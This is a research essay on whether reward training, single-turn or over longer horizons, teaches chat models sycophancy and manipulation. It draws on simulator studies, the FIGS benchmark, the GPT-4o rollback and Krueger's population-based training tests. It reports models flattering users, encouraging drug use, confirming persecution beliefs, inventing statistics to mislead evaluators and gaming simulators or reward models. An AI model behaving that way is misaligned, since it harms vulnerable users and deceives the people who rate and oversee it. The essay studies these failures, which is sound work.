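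The judge model's harm scores agreed well with human judgement. When the three researchers rated 150 replies, the model ranked them about as consistently as one of the researchers did, though it gave lower harm scores than they did in therapy talk and action advice. The simulated ratings used for training were less well supported, because a second language model often disagreed with them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with horizons longer than two turns, or with chat models released in 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unknown whether better multi-turn methods would find more manipulation than the ten-turn experiments did, or whether newer safety training would withstand this kind of training better.

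Training on conversations with simulated patients doesn't have to make a chatbot more harmful. *TherapyGym* (2026) rewarded a therapy chatbot for clinical skill and safety instead of the patients' approval. Human raters' scores for its clinical skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their measure of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

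## Whether real users reward replies that harm them

The simulated users in the manipulation experiments approved of harmful replies because their instructions described people who would. Training on real feedback would have the same result only if some real users also approved of such replies. The evidence on whether they do comes from experiments with paid participants and from users' ratings of a deployed chatbot.

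### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about a conflict with someone they know. They first gave 11 chat models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they weren't at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

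Two randomised experiments followed. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model was instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how people who got the sycophantic version answered differently from the others.

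| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

Users in the live chat showed a modest preference for the sycophantic model, rating its quality an average of 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the published margin of error implies that a random rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than a random rating of the other model about 59 per cent of the time. One such comparison is weak evidence, but a reward model trained on thousands of them would learn to score the sycophantic style higher.

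Both versions of the model took a side, so the experiments don't show how a balanced reply would have scored. Some participants may just have disliked being told they had behaved badly. In the live chats, no independent person judged who was in the wrong, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured participants' intentions straight after the chat, not what they later did.

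### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* studies ordinary use instead. The researchers used a language model to flag which of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude could lead a user to believe something false, or to hand over a moral judgement or a decision that depended on their own values. They call this disempowerment potential because they usually couldn't see what the user did afterwards.

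Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone facing bereavement and financial collapse at once. Moderate and severe cases were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

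Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of disempowerment. This is the most direct evidence that real feedback can favour the sort of reply rewarded in the manipulation experiments. However, the data are observational, and users may not have given the thumbs-up for the harmful part of the reply. Someone who asks for a complete script and gets one may be pleased with the convenience. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to the model.

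Replacing users with a general-purpose judge may not remove the problem. Anthropic had trained a preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on invented prompts it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

The Claude data also include people who used a general assistant as a companion. In 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many others as a romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" to preserve the partner's identity from one chat to the next. Irvine and colleagues' trial of a dedicated companion app measured only how much people used the app, so it provides no evidence on harm.

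### What users regret and what they don't

Users give a thumbs-up before most of a reply's consequences have happened. In a small number of the Claude conversations, the user came back and described what happened next. Some had sent a message Claude had written for them, often in a relationship, and regretted it immediately. They wrote, for example, "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

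By contrast, most users who had adopted a false belief still expressed it and showed no regret, even though some had filed documents, ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers found no cases of regret over a moral judgement, but they could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

Later feedback would therefore correct some harms and reinforce others. A complaint from the woman who sent the angry birthday message could lower the credit the model gets for approving it. But a man whom the model has convinced of a conspiracy may stay grateful for the whole conversation. A longer horizon then adds his later approval to the credit for the reply that convinced him, as it did with Bob. Asking users again after a week may not help with this kind of harm either.

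### How a model can exploit a simulated user

Developers can't repeatedly test manipulative replies on vulnerable people, so most research on multi-turn training uses simulators. The usual simulator is an assistant model instructed to act as a user, and it keeps some of an assistant's habits. Wang and colleagues, who compared prompted simulators with calibrated ones, say a prompted simulator may accept a wrong answer without complaint or reveal the right answer too early. It has the right answer in its prompt so that it can check the assistant's work.

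A simulator's tendency to accept errors matters most when its approval is the reward, because training then makes confident wrong answers more common. A person who needed the answer might have objected to a wrong one.

A simulator that leaks answers is a problem even when the reward is objective. In the editing experiment by Wang and colleagues, the reward was the similarity between the final document and a target text, so approval alone earned nothing. But a policy could raise its reward by getting the simulator to reveal parts of the target and copying them, which wouldn't work with a user who revealed less. This would fit the result that training against the prompted simulator made editing worse, but it doesn't prove the explanation. Other things changed too, such as conversation length, which grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000, and the same kind of training improved mathematics.

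Simulators' ratings of replies can differ from people's. Naous and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics and writing. The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.34 for prompted simulators of three sizes, and between 0.38 and 0.40 for simulators trained on real chat logs. Even for the trained simulators, the simulated ranking accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the human one. A policy trained to maximise such ratings can raise them in many ways that people wouldn't notice or would dislike.

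Making a simulated user more realistic can remove some weaknesses in its ratings and preserve others. Naous and colleagues restricted the simulated user's private thoughts in their training data to things a user could observe, such as whether the reply followed the instructions. A simulator that learns this well should miss false claims it cannot check, as a person would. Its ratings would then predict users' approval more accurately without being a better measure of whether the reply was true.

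### Training simulators to resemble people

Two projects from 2026 train simulators to be hard to tell apart from real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that has learned to imitate users' messages, then rewards it for conveying everything the user wants and for fooling a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell real messages from simulated ones.

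The simulator UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80 per cent of the user's requirements, end properly, avoid basic faults such as copying out the simulator's instructions, and pass as human with at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that had only been told to act as a user, passed the human-likeness test 10.2 per cent of the time because its messages were too polished and complete.

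In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the simulator has to imitate one particular person. A judge model is given that person's earlier messages, a real reply and a simulated one, and rates from 1 to 7 which reply is more likely to be real. In a similar test, human participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57 per cent of the time in chats and 50 per cent of the time in Reddit discussions. A rate of 50 per cent means that they couldn't tell the difference.

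In both projects, the simulator learned to exploit the model that scored it, just as an assistant can learn to exploit a simulator. When Gul and colleagues kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing fewer, longer messages, so they now retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. In the other project, the judge began to rate simulated replies as more human than real ones, so the researchers stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5.

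These tests check whether a message could have come from a person, but not whether the simulator is vulnerable in the same ways as that person, such as by giving a thumbs-up to the same harmful reply or becoming more dependent after the same compliment. A simulator can match the average user closely and still fail to match the one in 300 who matters most for manipulation. The training data may make this worse, because both Naous and colleagues and Gul and colleagues used only the part of WildChat that an automatic filter had classed as non-toxic. This is a sensible precaution, but it may remove conversations about self-harm or abuse, in which vulnerable users are more likely to appear.

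### What changed when researchers swapped the simulator

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of 500 scenarios, shows that the choice of simulator can greatly affect one measure and barely affect another. In each scenario, a simulated user sends five messages and pressures the assistant. The benchmark measures sycophancy, which includes giving in without new evidence and giving unearned praise. It also measures failures of "calibrated validation", in which the assistant ignores or distorts what the user has shared about their feelings, or overrides their choices.

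The researchers tested three assistants with three simulators, using 100 scenarios for each kind of failure. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant failed, with the simulators ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Assistant | Failure | DeepSeek V4 Flash as user | Gemma 4 as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42 | 38 | 42 |
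| | Validation | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67 | 70 | 72 |
| | Validation | 40 | 54 | 63 |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57 | 62 | 64 |
| | Validation | 10 | 12 | 31 |

Sycophancy rates barely changed, while validation failures rose by more than 20 points for every assistant. An audit of 28 conversations suggests that this was because the strongest simulator kept expressing vulnerable feelings and raised the personal stakes, whereas the weakest asked analytical questions that a detached assistant could answer well.

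The stable sycophancy rates are encouraging for people who use simulators to compare models, but all three simulators were language models following the same plan of arguments and pressure, so they may have agreed with each other and still differed from people. Pulipaka and colleagues used human labels to check the judge that scores the conversations, but the simulator swap involved no real users. The assistants also had an ordinary prompt in the sycophancy scenarios and one that stressed factual accuracy in the validation scenarios, which may account for part of the contrast between the two measures.

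Verdicts on individual conversations varied much more than the averages. When the researchers ran each sycophancy scenario three times, the assistant got the same verdict every time in only 49 to 62 per cent of scenarios. A benchmark can average out this variation over hundreds of scenarios, but in training it adds noise to the credit for each reply.

Only 6 per cent of the clearest sycophantic sentences in FIGS came in the assistant's first reply. This timing doesn't show how the model learned the behaviour. A model trained only on single replies can still give in on the fifth turn, because by then its prompt contains four turns of pressure.

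### Two ways for a simulator to be wrong

If a simulator is easier to fool than people are, the policy learns tricks that fail outside the experiment. The results then overstate the danger to users, and the trained assistant may perform worse. A simulator can also lack vulnerabilities that people have, in which case the policy gets no reward for exploiting them. A developer may then find no manipulation, release the model, and train it on live feedback from people who do reward manipulation.

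A single simulator can have both faults. It might accept any edit to a document, yet never simulate a user who grows lonely, remembers last week's conversation or loses a friend over a message they sent. The two errors don't cancel out, because they concern different tricks. The weakest simulator in FIGS made the second error when it failed to bring out the assistants' coldness. A more direct check would be to have simulators rate conversations like those flagged in the Claude data, and compare their ratings with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that real users gave.

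### Whether a small minority is enough

Williams and colleagues respond to doubts about their simulated users by arguing that a small gameable minority, such as the 2 per cent in their experiment, is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. This assumes that enough of the rated conversations come from gameable users, that something in the prompt identifies them, and that the model sometimes gives them a harmful reply, which they then reward.

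The Claude figures suggest that severe cases are rarer than 2 per cent, although a vulnerable user isn't necessarily a gameable one. The share of gameable users matters because the experiment kept only the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples. If every conversation with a gameable user were kept, a 2 per cent minority would supply 32 per cent of the good examples, a minority of one in 300 would supply about 5 per cent, and a minority of one in 1,000 would supply 1.6 per cent. It is an open question whether targeting still emerges at the two lower levels.

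A larger dataset increases the risk if, as Williams and colleagues expect, the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. If one in 300 of a million rated conversations is gameable, that is more than 3,000 examples. Dependent users may also be overrepresented because they talk more. If one user in 300 is gameable, and these users send ten times as many messages as others and rate the same share of them, they supply about 3 per cent of the ratings.

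The hardest condition to meet may be that the model produces a harmful reply in the first place. If a well-trained model encourages something dangerous once in 200 attempts, and one rated conversation in 300 comes from a gameable user, the two coincide about 17 times in a million. Training could easily miss such a rare signal, unless the same users also reward milder replies that gradually lead the model to harmful ones.

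This obstacle doesn't apply to flattery, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested already sided with the poster in half the cases where readers had condemned the poster. Participants' personality, background and attitude to AI made no significant difference to their preference for sycophantic replies, so the preference didn't seem limited to a particular group. When giving advice about personal conflicts, a model may therefore be able to raise its average rating by agreeing with everyone, without first having to identify a gullible minority.

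## Manipulation that pays off within a single reply

The case for single-turn training as a safeguard has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Harmful influence earns its reward in later turns.
2. Single-turn training gives a reply no credit for later turns.
3. Single-turn training therefore doesn't teach harmful influence.

Premise 2 describes the gradient correctly, although repeated retraining may reintroduce later effects. But the conclusion follows only if premise 1 holds for every kind of harmful influence, because influence that raises the rating of the same reply gets credit at any horizon. In the one-reply therapy conversations, encouraging drug use earned an immediate thumbs-up, so premise 1 was false for those simulated users. People also reward some misleading replies immediately.

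### Agreement with a mistaken user

The early evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which raters judged replies to their own messages. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points.

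The researchers also tested whether judges would prefer a convincing falsehood to a correction. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and scored the replies with the preference model from Claude 2's training (a reward model trained on comparisons). It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers, who hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

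Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 samples, so these figures measure how judges respond to unusually persuasive agreement, not how often an ordinary reply would fool them.

Optimizing against the same preference model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 sampled replies made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to whether users liked a piece of writing.

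### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e<sup>βr</sup>, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

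Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Let m<sub>1</sub> be the average of e<sup>βr</sup> over its agreeing replies and m<sub>0</sub> the average over its correcting ones. Training changes the probability of agreement by

$$p_{\text{new}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common if m<sub>1</sub> is larger than m<sub>0</sub>. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one and β is 1, a model that agreed 20 per cent of the time before training will agree 40 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that agreed 1 per cent of the time will agree 2.7 per cent of the time. A model that can already answer correctly and rarely agrees with a mistaken user is therefore harder to corrupt in a single round of training.

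Weak optimisation makes the kind of reply with the higher average reward more common. With strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. In an invented example, corrections always score 1, while agreeing replies score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time. Agreement has the lower average, 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 0.1) makes it rarer. With strong optimisation (β = 1), the occasional 5 outweighs the frequent 0s, and agreement becomes more common. Training can therefore increase sycophancy even when the reward model usually scores truthful replies higher, if it gives the most persuasive sycophantic replies very high scores.

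Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They built prompts around users' mistakes and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the best-scoring of several ordinary replies made sycophancy more common as the number of replies grew, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found effects in both directions.

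Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply. A person who believes a false claim will tend to prefer a reply that repeats it, but an independent annotator may not share the belief. They didn't test this, but if they are right, experiments with independent annotators underestimate how strongly user feedback rewards agreement.

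### Sycophancy without anyone's approval

More recent experiments show that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and that it can increase sycophancy even when nobody rewards agreement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five open families, before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions. Pre-trained models already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B". They gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong.

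Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version abandoned them more often. This was already true after training by imitation, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 the behaviour increased at every stage. The main experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also read only the letter of the answer, so they don't show what models do when they can reason first.

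*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in OLMo 3. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned 32 per cent of its correct answers under pressure, up from 12 per cent. Only 4 per cent of the training examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in 11 examples, but the assistant never wrongly gave in.

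Much of the effect came from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a small one wrote the rejected reply. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35 per cent, and swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6 per cent. Blank and colleagues then trained students on 15 different pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates.

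The student apparently learned a general difference between its teachers that wasn't visible in individual examples. The labels didn't depend on users' approval, so the model wasn't rewarded for influencing users within a single reply. But the result shows that a model can learn to give in on the second turn of a conversation from data made up almost entirely of single exchanges. The result also depends on the data. As in Yao and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3's original preference training slightly reduced the behaviour.

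Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that research on sycophancy generally doesn't measure how people perceive the replies. Counting how often a model abandons its answers shows how it behaves, but not whether users would have rewarded it. The experiments on advice after a quarrel are better evidence of what users reward, because the participants themselves rated the replies.

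### Convincing wrong answers

A model can also earn approval by making a wrong answer harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with one reply each. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

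They trained a Llama 2 model for the reading task against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two replies to their own prompts. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

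The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) |
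|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much to read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which made errors harder to find by reading. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

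However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected these in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll also worked on the manipulation experiments with simulated users, so he isn't objecting to the general idea that feedback can teach deception. Chandna and colleagues concede that their evidence is not comprehensive and stress that annotator feedback differs from user feedback.

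Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about how often standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. But premise 1 fails if misleading replies can earn immediate approval, and in their study people with limited time approved wrong answers right after reading them, regardless of why the model wrote them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's overly supportive but disingenuous responses to too much focus on "short-term feedback".

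According to the second post, the update combined the new reward based on thumbs ratings with better use of memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift. In some cases the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

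A new reward can have this effect without dominating training. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 lower than a frank one, and users' ratings score it 0.6 higher. If users' ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores 0.1 higher overall. If they make up 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

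Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update based on users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of judgement the new reward used.

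The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch even when trials with users look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in its feedback. Judging by the Claude conversations, later feedback could correct some harms and reinforce others.

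Neither post specifies the horizon. OpenAI describes rating the model's response to a prompt, which fits single-turn training. But a rating of one response can include a prediction of its later effects, as in CollabLLM, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned thumbs ratings into rewards. "Short-term feedback" could refer to how soon users gave their ratings or to how many turns counted. The episode supports the claim that immediate approval can favour flattery but can't show whether a different horizon would have prevented the problem.

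### What one reply can and cannot earn

If users rate each reply immediately after reading it, only that rating matters to single-turn training. The following invented scores show how much a manipulative reply gains or loses compared with an honest one:

| What the manipulative reply does | Change in its own rating | Change in later ratings | Horizon of one favours | Longer horizon favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
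| Flatters a user who likes it | +0.2 | 0 | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hides an error that the user discovers later | +0.3 | −0.5 | Manipulation | Honesty |
| Pleases the user and also makes them dependent | +0.1 | +0.4 | Manipulation | Manipulation, more strongly |
| Makes the user dependent without pleasing them more | 0 | +0.4 | Neither | Manipulation |
| Annoys the user now to gain more approval later | −0.2 | +0.5 | Honesty | Manipulation |

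Flattery, false confidence and concealment can all raise a model's reward within a single reply. Flattery only has to please the user. False confidence works if the user can't check the answer before rating it, and concealment works if the problem hasn't yet come to light. A longer horizon can discourage concealment when users later discover the truth and lower their ratings, much as it can discourage clickbait, but it doesn't help if they never find out.

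Dependence raises reward only through the user's later visits and ratings, so single-turn training doesn't reward it directly, but can still produce it as a side effect. If a lonely user likes being told that the chatbot understands him better than his friends do, training reinforces the remark, which also makes him more dependent. But if two replies please him equally, single-turn training doesn't favor the one that makes him more dependent.

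Single-turn training doesn't reward a model for giving up approval now to gain more later. A model might criticise a user's friends, receive a poor rating, and earn better ratings once the user has nobody else to talk to. Single-turn training makes the criticism less likely because it counts only the poor rating for that reply.

So premise 1 is true of only some harmful influence, and the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that single-turn training gives a model no direct credit for influence that increases reward only in later turns.

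### Is sycophancy milder than manipulation?

Someone could accept this and reply that what remains is mostly flattery, which is much less serious than manipulation, and they would be partly right. Many tests of sycophancy involve quiz answers or comments on poems, where giving in to the user does little harm. Manipulation in the ordinary sense also suggests a plan, while a sycophantic model only has to please the user in its current reply.

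But how harmful agreement is depends on what the user wants the model to agree with. The GPT-4o update flattered users, and OpenAI reports that it also tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. People who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise. In the therapy experiment, immediate approval was enough to teach a model to recommend drugs.

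Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the responses. Invented statistics that win over a hurried reader fit this description, and most people would call them deceptive whether or not the model had a plan.

The number of users matters too. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. If one in a thousand of them received seriously harmful encouragement even once in a week, that would be 500,000 people.

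The lack of a long-term plan still limits what a model can learn. To isolate a user from a trusted sister over several weeks, a model may have to give replies that the user dislikes at first, and single-turn training discourages those. But if the user is already furious with her sister, she may give a thumbs-up to advice to cut off contact, and single-turn training would then reinforce that advice.

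## How retraining and model selection can bring later effects back

A single-turn loss gives a reply no credit for its effects on later turns. But developers also choose which conversations to train on, how to score replies and which version of the model to release, and a reply's later effects can influence all of these choices. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues used small simulations to test whether a learner built to ignore the future does so.

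### A learner that should ignore the future

In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next reward by a full point. A program that always defects therefore earns −0.5 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With a horizon of one, the program should learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because it shows that later rewards have affected training. Flattery works like cooperation in Carroll and colleagues' case of the flattered user, since it loses 5 points immediately but raises the next rating by 20.

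Ordinary policy-gradient training passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many copies of the program at the same time. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, and the outer loop compared copies only by their reward on the last step of each interval. Even so, large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate.

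Suppose five copies are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 on that step, so the outer loop copies it. After that first step, each defector earns −0.5, less than the 0 that cooperators earn, and the outer loop starts to overwrite defectors. A copy's reward on a single step partly reflects what it did earlier, so selecting on that reward also favors copies whose earlier actions raised their later reward.

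A second test used prediction instead of rewards and gave the same result. The program had to guess two random numbers, each averaging zero, and guessing above 0.5 for the second made the first easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training settled on the correct guess of zero, but population-based training often pushed the second guess upwards.

Two control experiments helped explain the failures. In one, the outer loop instead used a policy gradient on the total reward over an interval, and the program cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as expected with a longer horizon. The other had no outer loop and used Q-learning with a horizon of one. The program mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. It averaged the rewards for each choice without taking its previous choice into account. Because it usually repeated that choice, most of its cooperation came just after it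 had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This failure depended on a starting state and a first memory that the researchers had set by hand, and without them the program always learned to defect.

### Readers who change to suit the recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A recommender learned to predict which article a reader would click. Showing an article to one type of reader made that type more interested in the topic and changed how often they used the site. Readers therefore changed under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop made them change more.

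The outer loop ran 20 recommenders and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. One type of reader usually took over the site within a few hundred steps. More accurate recommenders might change readers more anyway, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop changed readers more when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below. The result also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests did, so it shows that selection can have this effect but not how large it would be on a real site.

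As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that improves its situation then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the two simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although a population of ten with an outer-loop update at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the change in readers. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that setting, because the groups of readers become less alike over time and a recommender that fits one group may not fit the next.

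### Retraining on conversations the last model shaped

A chat model retrained on recent conversations learns from users and histories that its predecessor influenced. Let R(θ, φ) be the average single-turn reward of a new model θ with the users and histories that the old model φ left behind. Once θ has been in use for a while, its average reward is R(θ, θ), which splits into two parts:

$$R(\theta,\theta)=R(\theta,\phi)+\big[R(\theta,\theta)-R(\theta,\phi)\big]$$

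*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of models that influence what they predict, uses the equivalent formula for prediction errors. It calls improvement in the first part learning and improvement in the second part steering. Retraining maximises only the first part, because φ's users are already in the data and θ can't change them. Retraining alone therefore changes the data but doesn't reward the model for influencing users.

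Retraining on the changed data can still do harm. Suppose users accustomed to frank replies rate flattery 0.1 below frankness, while users accustomed to flattery rate it 0.1 above. If most training conversations come from users accustomed to flattery, retraining makes the model more flattering, which accustoms more users to flattery before the next round. If most come from the other group, the model becomes franker. Either outcome can last, because each model scores best on the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

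*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020), which founded this area of research, gave conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point. One condition is that the model's influence on the data is weak enough. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extended the theory to populations whose response also depends on their current state, a closer match to users with habits.

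Strong influence doesn't have to cause runaway drift either, according to Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his basic model, outcomes depend partly on a stable signal f\*, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the current model's predictions f<sub>t</sub>, because the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

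$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where α and β are the strengths of the two influences. If β is 1.5 and there is no penalty, each round multiplies the effect of the starting model by 1.5. With δ = 1, each round multiplies it by 0.75, so it dies out. If α is 0.1, the predictions settle at 0.2f\*, which has the wrong scale but ranks the videos correctly by quality. A related result covers models trained to imitate a mixture of their own text and real data. If 10 per cent of every training set is real, the gap between the model and the real data shrinks by a tenth each round.

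These are proofs about predictors and imitators, not experiments with chat models trained on rewards. The penalty pulls predictions towards zero, whereas RLHF's usual penalty pulls a model towards its starting point. The stable signal is the part of users' reactions that doesn't depend on the model, so if people like flattery whichever model they have been using, retraining may settle on flattery.

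Retraining can reward influence if the developer pools ratings from several versions of a model. Suppose each session has one reply, and users arrive in the mood that the last session left them in. Using Carroll and colleagues' scores, let one version be frank 90 per cent of the time and another flatter 90 per cent of the time, with equally many users:

| Source of ratings | Average for frank replies | Average for flattering replies |
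|---|---|---|
| Mostly frank version | 7 | 2 |
| Mostly flattering version | 23 | 18 |
| Both together | 8.6 | 16.4 |

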